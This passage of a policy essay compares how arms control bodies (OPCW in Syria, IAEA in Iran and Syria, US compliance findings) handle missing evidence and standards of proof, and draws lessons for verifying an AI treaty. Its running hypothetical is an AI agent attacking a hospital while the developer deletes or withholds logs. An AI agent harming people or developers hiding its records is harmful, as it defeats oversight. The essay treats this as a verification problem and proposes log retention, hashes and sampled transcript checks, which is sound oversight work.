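2. *Notice.* The accused knew, or should have known, that the record might matter. A letter from an accuser gives notice, but so can the accused's own discovery. Once OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach, the company could hardly have deleted the agent's logs and pleaded ignorance because Services Australia had not yet complained.
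3. *Fault.* Somebody chose to refuse or delete, or was careless enough to deserve some consequence.
4. *Relevance.* The record would probably have shown something about the disputed fact, and other evidence already points the same way.
5. *No convincing innocent explanation.* Storage limits, privacy law and a broken disk are all possible, and the tribunal should hear evidence on them.

Some arms control treaties make refusal itself a breach, so a tribunal can penalise it without guessing what the withheld record contained.

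American federal courts apply a stricter written test. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic records that a party should have preserved for current or expected litigation but lost because it didn't take reasonable steps, and that can't be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. But the judge may presume that the lost records were unfavourable only after finding that the party *intended* to deprive its opponent of them, so even gross carelessness isn't enough.

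The intent requirement protects people who make honest mistakes with enormous amounts of data. But if it were the only rule for AI red lines, it would reward a developer that deletes everything after a day and has done so since before any dispute arose. A treaty should therefore set a minimum period for keeping agent logs. Even a careless breach of that duty could justify a penalty, while the presumption about what the missing logs contained could still depend on intent or something close to it.

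A court can order a company to preserve records before they are deleted, as one did in the copyright dispute between OpenAI and The New York Times and other publishers. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had asked it to remove. OpenAI objected that the order undermined its privacy promises, since it normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June, and the duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September.

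The order's main effect was to take away OpenAI's innocent explanation for later deletions, though it did not find that OpenAI had destroyed evidence to win the case. Before 13 May, deleting data after 30 days was routine, but afterwards the same deletion would have broken a court order. The International Court of Justice can do something similar through its interim orders, and in 2020 it ordered Myanmar to preserve evidence about the Rohingya.

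An earlier episode in the dispute shows why fault needs separate proof. In November 2024 the publishers' lawyers reported that OpenAI engineers had erased search results that the publishers' experts had gathered on a machine OpenAI supplied. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was intentional. The experts lost time, which could justify making OpenAI pay for the repeated work, but the loss of the results was not evidence of what they had shown.

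### The same deletion, twice

Return to the hospital. On 1 May the developer's system deletes the network logs of the cluster of computers that ran the agent. The hospital later argues that the logs would have shown the attack. The same files disappear on the same day in both of these versions:

| | Routine deletion | Targeted deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to keep the logs | None. Company policy has deleted all network logs after 60 days for two years | A treaty requires developers to keep logs once they receive a complaint |
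| Notice | The hospital first complains on 20 May | The hospital complains on 10 April and names the cluster |
| Fault | An automatic process runs on schedule | The company suspends automatic deletion, but a manager has this cluster's logs deleted by hand |
| Relevance | The logs might have shown the attack | The logs might have shown the attack |
| Innocent explanation | Yes, the schedule | The manager mentions storage costs, but the company kept larger logs from other clusters |

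Suppose the tribunal's other evidence makes it 30% likely that the agent attacked the hospital. If the logs were deleted on a routine schedule, they would have been deleted whether or not they showed an attack. The deletion therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 30%.

Suppose that in the targeted version a developer would delete the logs like this 40% of the time if its agent had attacked, and 5% of the time if it had not, perhaps because a manager misunderstood the instructions. The likelihood ratio is 40 divided by 5, or 8. The odds of an attack rise from 3:7 to 24:7, a probability of about 77%. That meets the balance of probabilities but falls well short of the "fully conclusive" standard.

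The result depends heavily on how common innocent mistakes like this are. If they happened 20% of the time at the company, the likelihood ratio would be only 2 and the probability would reach just 46%. The tribunal would learn more from asking who gave the instruction, and how often the company had made similar mistakes, than from further argument about how suspicious the deletion looked. The inference would also be limited to what network logs can show, which might include the agent's traffic to the hospital but not whether the company's executives or the host government knew about it.

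## Chemical weapons inspectors in Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty Syria joined in 2013. Its investigators who worked on chemical attacks in Syria's civil war could only ask for evidence, whereas the International Court of Justice can order a state to preserve it. The Syrian government refused to deal with the investigators, but they still named the Syrian air force as the attacker in several cases, using a standard of proof well below the Court's.

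### Who finds the facts and who declares the breach

The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission decides whether somebody used chemical weapons, or probably did, but doesn't say who. The Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) then tries to name the attacker. It can't declare that a state broke the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the OPCW's *IIT Coordinator's remarks* (2023), the head of the team said that this task belonged to the policy-making bodies and to courts. The policy-making bodies are the Executive Council, which has 41 member states, and the Conference, in which every member state has a vote.

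The OPCW's member states created the identification team in June 2018 to replace a joint investigation with the UN. That investigation had blamed Syria for an attack with sarin, a nerve agent, on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia, which has a veto in the Security Council but not at the OPCW, then blocked the investigation's renewal in the Council.

### "Reasonable grounds to believe"

The team's first report, OPCW (2020), covers three attacks in March 2017 on Ltamenah, a rebel-held village in north-western Syria. To name an attacker, the team needed enough reliable information, consistent with other information, to satisfy an ordinarily prudent person.

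A footnote calls this standard "akin to 'reasonable suspicion'", although lawyers often treat suspicion as a lower standard. Another footnote compares it with the test for an arrest warrant at the International Criminal Court. That court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict, so on this comparison the team's findings would be enough for an arrest warrant but not for a conviction.

The team gave three reasons for its choice. Other international fact-finding bodies use the same standard, and it suits serious allegations that courts will investigate further. It also fits the duty of OPCW staff to tell the Council about "doubts, ambiguities or uncertainties" over a state's compliance, which they could hardly do if they had to be certain first.

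A single standard of proof sets a minimum but doesn't show how far the evidence exceeded it. The Ltamenah report calls its conclusions the only ones that could reasonably be reached, which sounds closer to the Court's test for genocidal intent than to the standard for an arrest warrant. The earlier joint investigation was more informative. It graded evidence as overwhelming, substantial or sufficient, according to The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, and rated its evidence on Khan Shaykhun as sufficient, the lowest grade.

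### The attack of 30 March 2017

At about six in the morning on 30 March, people in southern Ltamenah heard an aircraft and then several impacts, one quieter than the others. At least 60 people fell ill. Many were shaking and some lost consciousness, and medical staff reported pinpoint pupils, a typical sign of a nerve agent.

Local spotters, who warned residents of air raids, had reported a Syrian Su-22 warplane leaving Shayrat airbase. According to other sources, it left at 5:36 and returned at 6:03. Shayrat is about 95 kilometres from the attack site, so the bomb must have fallen a few minutes before six, which is consistent with the witnesses' rough estimates. Only the Syrian air force flew Su-22s in the area.

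Much of the remaining evidence was equally consistent with a staged attack. The weather that morning suited the use of sarin, but someone staging an attack could have chosen the same morning. The report concedes that the crater, on its own, could have come from a charge set off on the ground.

The wreckage was more useful. Specialists thought it more than likely that seven pieces came from an M4000, an aerial bomb that only Syria made. Two were intact plugs from the holes used to fill the bomb. Specialists had considerable difficulty opening them, and inside they found chemicals characteristic of sarin made by Syria's method. A broken piece of the bomb's mixing paddle contained the same kind of chemicals and grease that would have lubricated the paddle.

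The OPCW also had samples of a key sarin ingredient from Syria's former stockpile. A laboratory made sarin from two of them, and the chemicals it observed strongly matched those from Ltamenah. (The full analysis is in an annex that only member states can read.)

The team then tested other explanations:

| Rival explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Somebody set off an empty M4000 on the ground and added sarin later | The fuze had worked normally on impact, and the closed plugs had sarin-related chemicals inside |
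| The bomb was an M4000 that Syria had converted to ordinary explosives | A converted bomb would have left smaller, sharper fragments over a wider area |
| Rebels planted old fragments from a Syrian test range | The team couldn't confirm that rebels ever held the range, and had information that Syria tested the M4000 there with mustard agent, not sarin |
| Somebody stole sarin or bombs from Syria | Syria insisted that it had always controlled its stockpile, and the team found no sign of a loss |

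The evidence against the first explanation is the strongest, because a faker would have had to get the right chemicals into closed parts without leaving signs of tampering. The evidence against theft is weaker, because it relies partly on the accused government's word. The team also argued that rebels capable of such an elaborate fake would have ensured a better chain of custody. I find this unconvincing, because it treats a weakness in the evidence as a sign that the evidence is genuine.

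### Working without access

The investigators never visited Ltamenah. They interviewed 20 people, received help from 16 states, and commissioned studies of satellite images, videos and debris. Other people had collected the samples, so part of the chain of custody was well documented and the rest was reconstructed.

The handling of a sample was well documented only after the OPCW received it. Staff then sealed it, recorded each transfer and sent portions to two laboratories. They included control samples, some containing relevant chemicals and some clean, which would show whether a laboratory missed sarin or reported it where there was none.

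The chain of custody was harder to establish for the period before the OPCW received the evidence. A metal fragment from the attack of 24 March reached the OPCW almost 11 months later. The team traced it through videos of the crater, had a specialised institute confirm the filming location, and interviewed witnesses about who had collected the fragment and passed it on. The team set aside a second fragment because it could not fully confirm the chain of custody and experts were unsure where the piece came from.

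*How the OPCW's investigation of the Douma incident was nobbled* disputes this kind of reconstruction. It criticizes the Fact-Finding Mission for relying on groups linked to the Syrian opposition, and questions how intact sarin could have survived for so long on munition parts left in the open. The first objection is fair because these groups had an interest in the result, and it makes the closed plugs especially important. The plugs also partly answer the second objection, because a closed part protects its contents from the weather.

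The team could have drawn an adverse inference from Syria's refusal to cooperate, but decided not to. It reasoned that such attacks needed approval from the top of the armed forces, but it could not establish the specific chain of command to its own standard. It therefore named an air force brigade and an airbase in its finding, but no commander.

### The dispute over Douma

On 7 April 2018, during a government offensive, 43 people died in an apartment building in Douma, near Damascus. Investigators found a yellow gas cylinder on its roof and another in a bedroom nearby. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syria a week later, so any doubt about the attack also weakened their justification for the bombing.

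In March 2019, the Fact-Finding Mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical had been used as a weapon, according to Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019). It said the chemical was "likely" chlorine and that the cylinders were a "possible" source of the gas.

Two months later, a group of academics critical of the OPCW published a leaked assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector. He thought it more probable that the cylinders were placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. A second inspector, Brendan Whelan, challenged the findings in a letter to the OPCW's director-general. A United Nations (2020) document summarises Henderson's statement that by July 2018 the team had serious misgivings about whether a chemical attack had happened.

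The OPCW investigated the leak. Its *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), which calls Henderson "Inspector A" and Whelan "Inspector B", found that Henderson had measured one of the sites and helped to process the cylinders, but was not a member of the mission. He had given confidential files to university professors after his team leader told him not to involve outsiders. Whelan had never left the command post in Damascus, and had agreed in writing to the interim report. Neither man had seen the evidence from the mission's last seven months, when it did most of its analysis. Both refused to cooperate with the inquiry, which could not establish who had leaked the assessment.

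These are good reasons to give the dissent less weight, but they don't refute it. A breach of confidentiality doesn't show that Henderson was wrong about what made the hole in the roof, and the inquiry never assessed his calculations.

The most serious criticism is that the OPCW consulted experts and then left them out of its reporting. According to leaked minutes, German toxicologists told the mission in June 2018 that the victims' symptoms did not fit chlorine. Transcend's *‘Highly Protected’*, an article that sides with the inspectors, reports that the OPCW has since admitted concealing both the consultation and the advice. Even if the mission had good reasons to reject the advice, readers needed to know about it.

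The identification team reopened the case and answered much of this in January 2023. It had 66 witness statements, data on 70 samples, gas dispersion models and test drops of cylinders, though Syria again denied it access to the site. OPCW (2023) concludes that there were reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders. One ruptured on the rooftop and quickly released very high concentrations of chlorine, which would help explain why people died before they could escape. The team also investigated the alternative explanations that Syria and other states suggested, and found no concrete information to support them.

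The 2023 finding is based on far more evidence than Henderson had, and anyone who thinks the cylinders were planted must also explain the 43 deaths. But the second team, which agreed with the first, worked for the same organisation, so it was less independent than outside reviewers would have been.

In late 2025, a Geneva tribunal that hears employment cases for international organisations ordered the OPCW to reverse its sanction against Whelan and pay damages, as Whelan (2026) recounts. His supporters called this vindication. Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria* (2026) points out that the tribunal decided the case on disciplinary procedure and did not consider what happened in Douma.

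The OPCW could have avoided much of this by publishing the disagreement itself. The International Court of Justice publishes dissenting opinions with its judgments, so nobody can later claim they were suppressed. A technical body could attach a dissent to its report, along with a reply and a note of which evidence the dissenter had seen. It should also disclose any expert advice it rejected and explain why. Opponents will quote a published dissent, but they also quoted Henderson's unpublished one, and they did so without the OPCW's reply.

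### From a finding to a penalty

The Executive Council acted on the Ltamenah report in July 2020, by 29 votes to three with nine abstentions. As The Trench explains, the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons and the places where it had made and stored those used in Ltamenah. Syria did not comply. In April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time it had done this to any member.

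The convention sets no standard of proof for these votes. The identification team could justify a modest standard because others were supposed to build on its work, but the Council did not then hear witnesses or test samples itself. In effect, Syria was punished on evidence strong enough for an arrest warrant. That is easier to defend here because the penalty was mild and Syria could have ended it by cooperating, but the same standard would be a poor basis for sanctions or force.

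Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities let inspectors in. In May 2026 an OPCW team found extensive documents and undeclared chemical munitions, including rockets of the type used in the 2013 sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus (Global Issues, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). In July the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights, citing a "significant change in circumstances" (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). By September Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs under the resumed inspections (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026).

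The finds show that Assad's government had not declared everything, as inspectors had long suspected. They don't prove who bombed Ltamenah or Douma. They also slightly weaken one of the team's arguments, because a government that hid weapons is an unreliable source on whether it controlled them. The documents could be more valuable than the munitions if they reveal who ordered the attacks.

### Putting a strength on a chemical match

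The Ltamenah report says that the sarin "strongly correlates" with what Syria's production method would yield. It doesn't say how often sarin from another source would look the same, which would be needed to calculate a likelihood ratio. The OPCW's scientific advisers are now taking an interest in such methods. The OPCW's *Chemical Forensics* (2026), published in April, introduces the statistical evaluation of evidence and lists the likelihood ratio among its terms. It also explains that progress will be slow because chemical attacks are rare, there are few reference samples, and states are reluctant to share sensitive data.

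Even without numbers, this way of thinking would make reports clearer. In the second Ltamenah attack, on 25 March, a chlorine cylinder went through the roof of a hospital. A forensic institute compared images of a cylinder inside the hospital with images of one outside. The report says it was "extremely more probable" that they showed the same cylinder. Forensic scientists normally use such phrases more narrowly, to mean that the similarities are more probable if the cylinders are the same than if they are different. The probability that they are the same also depends on how many similar cylinders lay nearby.

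### What AI investigators could copy

An AI treaty could copy the OPCW's division of labour. One team would establish what an AI agent did, another would identify who ran it, and a separate body would decide whether the treaty was breached. The treaty should improve on the OPCW's system by stating how sure that body must be to find a breach.

Investigators could also list rival explanations at the start, as the Ltamenah team did. If an agent appears to have attacked a hospital, perhaps a person told it to, an intruder was using the developer's account, or somebody altered the logs. Evidence is useful if it would look different under each explanation. Invented incidents, which could have tested Anthropic's transcript search, would serve the same purpose as the OPCW's control samples. An inspectorate should also include transcripts known to be clean.

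The chemical evidence has no equivalent in AI. Sarin carries traces of how it was made, and those traces survived inside a closed plug although nobody had planned to preserve them. An AI agent leaves only the records that computers keep, and many systems delete those on a schedule. The model's weights don't help much either, because they are identical in every copy and so can't show which copy carried out an attack.

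The nearest substitute for the closed plug is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, which comes out different if anyone edits the file. If a developer sent an outside body a hash of its agents' logs every day, investigators could tell whether anyone had altered the logs afterwards. They couldn't use the hash to tell whether a log was complete to begin with, or to recover one that the developer had deleted.

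## Nuclear inspectors in Iran and Syria

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, usually has inspectors in a country before anyone accuses that country of a violation. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Each signs a safeguards agreement that obliges it to declare its nuclear material and let inspectors check it. The IAEA can therefore find a state in breach for failing to cooperate, without proving that it was building a bomb. It made such a finding against Iran in June 2025, and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

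### Counting the declared material

A state reports how much uranium and plutonium it has, and inspectors check the report much as auditors check accounts. They count and weigh the containers, take samples and apply seals. Their goals depend on the *significant quantity*, which the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines as roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. A timeliness goal sets how soon inspectors should be able to detect that material is missing.

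| Material | Significant quantity | Usual timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | One month, or three months in spent fuel |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg | One month, or three months in spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month, or three months in spent fuel |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (about 10 tonnes of natural uranium) | One year |
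| Thorium | 20 tonnes | One year |

Inspectors rarely have time to check everything, so they sample. Suppose a store holds 100 identical containers, each with 5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Anyone who wants a significant quantity has to empty five. If inspectors open 37 containers at random, and always recognise an empty one, they have about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the five. For a 50% chance they need to open only 13. (The usual approximation is n = N(1 − β^(1/d)), where N is the number of containers, d the number emptied, and β the accepted chance of missing them all.)

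Inspectors can then calculate how much a clean result should lower their suspicion. If they had thought it 10% likely that somebody had emptied five containers, a clean check of 37 would cut that to about 1%. The same calculation wasn't possible for Anthropic's search of its transcripts, because nobody had measured how often the search missed an incident.

This arithmetic works only for material on the state's list. The IAEA also tries to detect secret production at declared plants and undeclared material anywhere in the country. Inspectors can't take a random sample of buildings they don't know about, so they rely on satellite images, trade records, traces of uranium and intelligence from other governments.

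### What a clean conclusion covers

Each year the IAEA draws a conclusion about each state with a safeguards agreement in force, and the wording depends on what inspectors had the right to check. India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the NPT, have agreements that cover only specified items. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that those items "remained in peaceful activities", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The five nuclear powers within the treaty get a similar conclusion about selected facilities.

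For many other states, the IAEA concludes that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, which doesn't rule out a secret programme. A stronger finding, which the IAEA calls the broader conclusion, is that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For this, the state must also have an additional protocol in force, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, and the IAEA must have found no indication of undeclared material or activities.

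The IAEA does not state its confidence as a percentage, even for the broader conclusion. It says that "absolute assurance" is impossible and that it aims to give "credible assurances". It can also decline to draw a conclusion, which is useful for a technical body because it can report that it doesn't know without clearing or accusing the state.

### Who decides on non-compliance

"Non-compliance" has no agreed definition. The term appears in neither the NPT nor the safeguards agreements, according to *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026). The IAEA's glossary defines it as a violation of a state's safeguards obligations, but the glossary has no legal status, and its definition doesn't distinguish a late form from a hidden reactor. Alvira presumes that governments left the term undefined to allow for unusual cases.

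The IAEA's staff assess the technical evidence, and its director general reports to the 35-state Board of Governors. The Board decides by majority vote whether there was non-compliance, with no written standard of proof. Its members are governments with allies and interests, so two cases with similar evidence can end differently.

The safeguards agreements also give the Board an easier test. The Board can report a state to the Security Council if it finds that the IAEA "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material to weapons. The Board doesn't have to prove diversion, so the state bears much of the risk of inconclusive evidence.

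### The four Iranian sites

In September 2018, public reports described a warehouse in Turquzabad, a district of Tehran, as a store for nuclear material. The IAEA couldn't confirm this at first, so it didn't confront Iran. It watched the site by satellite and, from early November, saw signs that someone was scraping the ground. It questioned Iran in January 2019 and took samples in February.

This account comes from the IAEA's *与伊朗伊斯兰共和国缔结的《不扩散核武器条约》相关保障协定* (2025), the Chinese text of its report of 31 May 2025. The report covers four sites:

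| Site | What the IAEA concluded | What inspectors found there |
|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | In 2003, staff drilled uranium metal to make neutron sources, devices that start the chain reaction in a bomb | Iran had razed the site by March 2004, before inspectors arrived |
| Varamin | A pilot plant turned uranium ore into uranium oxide from 1999 to 2003 | Particles of processed natural uranium |
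| Marivan | Iran tested explosives for a bomb design in 2003 | Particles of depleted uranium |
| Turquzabad | Iran stored material or contaminated equipment from the earlier programme there from 2009 to 2018 | Several kinds of uranium particle, some enriched to as much as 18% |

The best physical evidence connects Turquzabad to a Tehran laboratory that made uranium metal between 1995 and 2000. The laboratory made nearly all of that metal from one foreign supplier's material, which had distinctive proportions of uranium-234 and uranium-236. Inspectors found particles with the same proportions at Turquzabad.

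The laboratory's uranium accounts didn't balance either. In 2014 the discrepancy was within the margin of measurement error, because inspectors could only estimate how much uranium was in the solid waste. In 2022 Iran dissolved the waste, and the IAEA could measure it properly. The tank also held other uranium, but inspectors could calculate the laboratory's share from how far the uranium-236 had been diluted. This time the discrepancy was far beyond the margin of error, which was evidence that uranium was missing.

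Inspectors also tested Iran's explanations. Iran suggested that the Turquzabad particles came from scrap equipment sold through a uranium plant at Bandar Abbas, but the particles lacked impurities common at that plant. The IAEA admitted that it had no explanation of its own for the enriched particles.

The IAEA concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan had been part of an undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. It couldn't tell whether Iran had used up the undeclared material, mixed it with declared stocks, or still had it. But it reported "no credible indications of ongoing, undeclared structured nuclear programme". The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern and Focus on Pragmatic* called this passage critical.

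### The finding of 12 June 2025

The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions. The resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), bases this finding on Iran's failures since 2019 to provide "full and timely cooperation" over undeclared material and activities. The Board separately found that the IAEA could not verify that no material had been diverted. It did not find that Iran had diverted material or was building a weapon.

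Failure to cooperate was comparatively easy to prove. The IAEA had its own letters, Iran's answers, and dated satellite images. At Marivan, for example, demolition began in July 2019, immediately after the IAEA told Iran what it had found at Turquzabad. Iran refused access in January 2020 and granted it that August. Inspectors couldn't enter a control bunker on that visit, and it was gone by January 2021.

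The resolution repeats the report's conclusion about the old programme but leaves out the sentence about finding no credible sign of a current one, which made the finding easier to misread. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June, and Alvira notes reports that Israel timed the strikes to follow the resolution and used it to justify war. A campaign of that size takes long preparation, so the vote probably didn't cause it, but a finding about cooperation was a poor justification for war.

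Specialists had disagreed beforehand about what the Board should do with the report. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, wanted it to refer Iran to the Security Council at once. The Arms Control Association thought the evidence of safeguards violations was clear, but warned that a censure during American talks with Iran could cause escalation. The Board took a middle course by deferring the formal report to the Council. According to Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution*, diplomats expected that report to need a second resolution, as it had after the Board's previous non-compliance finding in 2005.

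### Iran's objections

Iran had set out its case on 3 June in a note that the IAEA circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It argued that in 2015 the Board had closed the inquiry into past weapons work. The Arms Control Association replied that inspectors were trying to account for nuclear material, which Iran must help them do however old the activity is. Iran had a better complaint about Lavisan-Shian and Marivan, two matters that the IAEA had called "no longer outstanding" before discussing them at length in the new report. The IAEA says this phrase doesn't mean "resolved", but an accused state could reasonably expect it to.

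Iran also objected that the accusations came from Israel, its enemy. The objection is strongest for Lavisan-Shian, where inspectors had no samples and relied heavily on documents and photographs, and much weaker for Turquzabad, where they collected the particles themselves.

Iran blamed the uranium particles on sabotage. It gave the IAEA Persian documents and printed emails that supposedly revealed a network of saboteurs, but no direct evidence that anyone had planted uranium. When the IAEA asked about security cameras at Turquzabad, Iran said workers had installed them only after the site became public. The IAEA said that photographs, including some in Iranian media, showed the cameras there earlier. Iran denied that its media had such photographs and complained that nobody had shown them to it. The IAEA could settle this dispute by publishing the photographs. A saboteur would also have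 needed uranium with the laboratory's signature, and the laboratory's declared material had been under IAEA seal since 2003.

Finally, Iran said there was no evidence of diversion and that the NPT doesn't prohibit enriching uranium to 60%. The IAEA agrees that enrichment under safeguards isn't forbidden in itself, and the Board never said it had proof of diversion. Iran's argument is a good reply to the charge of building a bomb but doesn't address the charge of failing to cooperate.

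### Losing track of the uranium

The bombing stopped inspections, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June 2025. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Inspectors later returned to many undamaged sites, but in November Iran cancelled the agreement on procedures for their work. The inspectors stopped work again when the United States and Israel launched new attacks on 28 February 2026.

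The IAEA's June 2026 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions*, says that the agency can't establish the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. The agency's last estimate included 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month.

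By November 2026 the gap had lasted 17 months. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power station in the previous quarter. The IAEA doesn't know exactly where one declared enrichment plant at Isfahan is. It had planned to inspect the plant on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

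Iran's envoy, Reza Najafi, says that blaming Iran reverses cause and effect (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)). The attacks explain why the inspectors left, and they give Iran a credible reason to fear revealing where its uranium is. They explain less well why Iran also keeps inspectors out of sites that the 2025 attacks left undamaged. In court, Iran's fear would weaken any adverse inference from its refusal to admit inspectors, but not its duty to report.

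Even if inspectors regain access and find 400 kg of the 440.9 kg, they may be unable to tell whether bombs scattered the rest or somebody removed it.

### Dair Alzour

Inspectors got an answer about a suspected nuclear site in Syria 19 years late. Israel bombed the building, at Dair Alzour in the east of the country, in September 2007. Syria cleared the ruins and built over the site. It let inspectors visit once, in June 2008, and they found particles of processed natural uranium. Syria said the building had been a non-nuclear military site and that the particles came from Israeli missiles. It refused further access.

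In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared, but it did not say what probability "very likely" meant. It relied on the particles, satellite images, Syrian purchases and information from other governments. In June the Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to find Syria in non-compliance for building an undeclared reactor. The Security Council took no action.

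In 2024 inspectors sampled three other sites they suspected were linked to the reactor, and found many uranium particles at one. The new Syrian government then gave them much better access. In August 2026 they visited Dair Alzour and a second location that Syria had identified. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor* reports that they found cooling equipment "consistent with a nuclear reactor" and about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, including 55 tonnes of fuel rods. The 73 tonnes amount to about seven significant quantities. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the reactor had been nearly complete and could have produced material for weapons (Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026)).

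The fuel rods are stronger evidence than the cooling equipment, which could have served other purposes. The rods confirm the 2011 judgement, and Syria's old explanation is now very hard to believe. The case shows that inspectors can reach a sound conclusion about a destroyed building from indirect evidence, though one correct judgement doesn't show how often the IAEA is right when it calls something "very likely".

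In 2011 the Board accepted the more serious fact, that Syria had a secret reactor, on less than certain evidence. In 2025, by contrast, it could find Iran in breach without resolving any question about a current weapons programme.

### North Korea's refusal

North Korea is the clearest precedent for treating refusal as a breach. In 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. The IAEA's samples suggested several occasions, and satellite pictures showed two sites that looked like nuclear waste stores. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection, one that goes beyond routine visits, at both sites. North Korea refused, saying both were military. On 1 April the IAEA's Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, although nobody had shown how much plutonium it was hiding or that it had made a weapon.

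Safeguards agreements of this type let the Board decide that a step is "essential and urgent" for verification. The state must then take that step without delay, even while it disputes the matter. The Board used those words in its resolutions on Iran, so Iran was already obliged to meet the inspectors' requests before the Board made its finding.

A state's refusal to cooperate with inspectors is poor evidence of what it is hiding. North Korea and Iraq both obstructed inspectors for years. North Korea went on to test a nuclear weapon in 2006, but Iraq turned out to have no active weapons programme in 2003.

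### A duty of access for AI

An AI treaty could require developers to hand over an agent's logs, or to allow supervised tests, within a fixed time. To prove a breach, inspectors would need to show that a developer failed to comply with a valid request by the deadline. They wouldn't have to settle what "autonomously" means or predict what a model can do.

Such a duty needs a threshold for making requests, or rivals could use invented tips to get at a company's secrets. The Turquzabad inquiry is a reasonable model, because the IAEA looked for its own supporting evidence before it questioned Iran. If the penalty for refusing a request is much lighter than the consequences of getting caught, a developer whose agent has attacked a hospital will refuse. A penalty that grows each month would reduce the incentive to hold out.

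Inspectors could also set detection goals for logs. Suppose a developer lists 100,000 agent runs and the inspectors want a 90% chance of catching at least one bad run if there are 50 or more. They would need to read about 4,500 randomly chosen transcripts, assuming they recognise any bad run they read. They would still need billing or electricity records to check for runs the developer left off the list.

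A correct finding that a developer denied access can still mislead people. If a developer withholds the logs of an agent suspected of attacking a hospital, journalists will probably report the refusal as proof of the attack. The deciding body should state the breach and the limits of its finding in the same sentence, for example by saying that the developer withheld the logs and that the body has not determined whether the agent attacked the hospital. It should also report any evidence in the developer's favour, which the Board failed to do for Iran.

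## United States findings of treaty violations, from Krasnoyarsk to the INF Treaty

The United States often does not wait for an international inspectorate before accusing other states of breaking arms control treaties. It gathers evidence, mostly with satellites and spies, decides whether this proves a violation, and announces the result while keeping much of the evidence secret. Other governments then have to decide whether to believe the accusation.

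### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. A large radar can direct such defences as well as warn of an attack, so the treaty required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of the country and face outward. In July 1983 an American satellite spotted a ten-storey radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. The Soviets had been building it for several years, but cloud and long northern nights had delayed its detection, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*.

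In January 1984 President Ronald Reagan sent Congress findings on seven Soviet compliance issues, which Reagan Library (1984) reproduces. They were worded with different degrees of confidence:

| Charge | Wording of the finding |
|---|---|
| Involvement in the use of toxins and other chemical weapons in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan | "repeatedly violated" |
| The Krasnoyarsk radar | "almost certainly constitutes a violation" |
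| Deploying a banned missile, the SS-16 | "probable violation", on "somewhat ambiguous" evidence |
| Underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons | "likely violation", with no "definitive conclusion" |

A year later, Reagan dropped the "almost certainly" and told Congress in a letter that the Soviet Union "has violated" the ABM Treaty (Reagan Library, 1985). The letter cited the same three features of the radar as before (its siting, orientation and capability) and no new evidence. Congress also received a classified report, so the public couldn't tell whether the evidence had improved or only the wording had changed.

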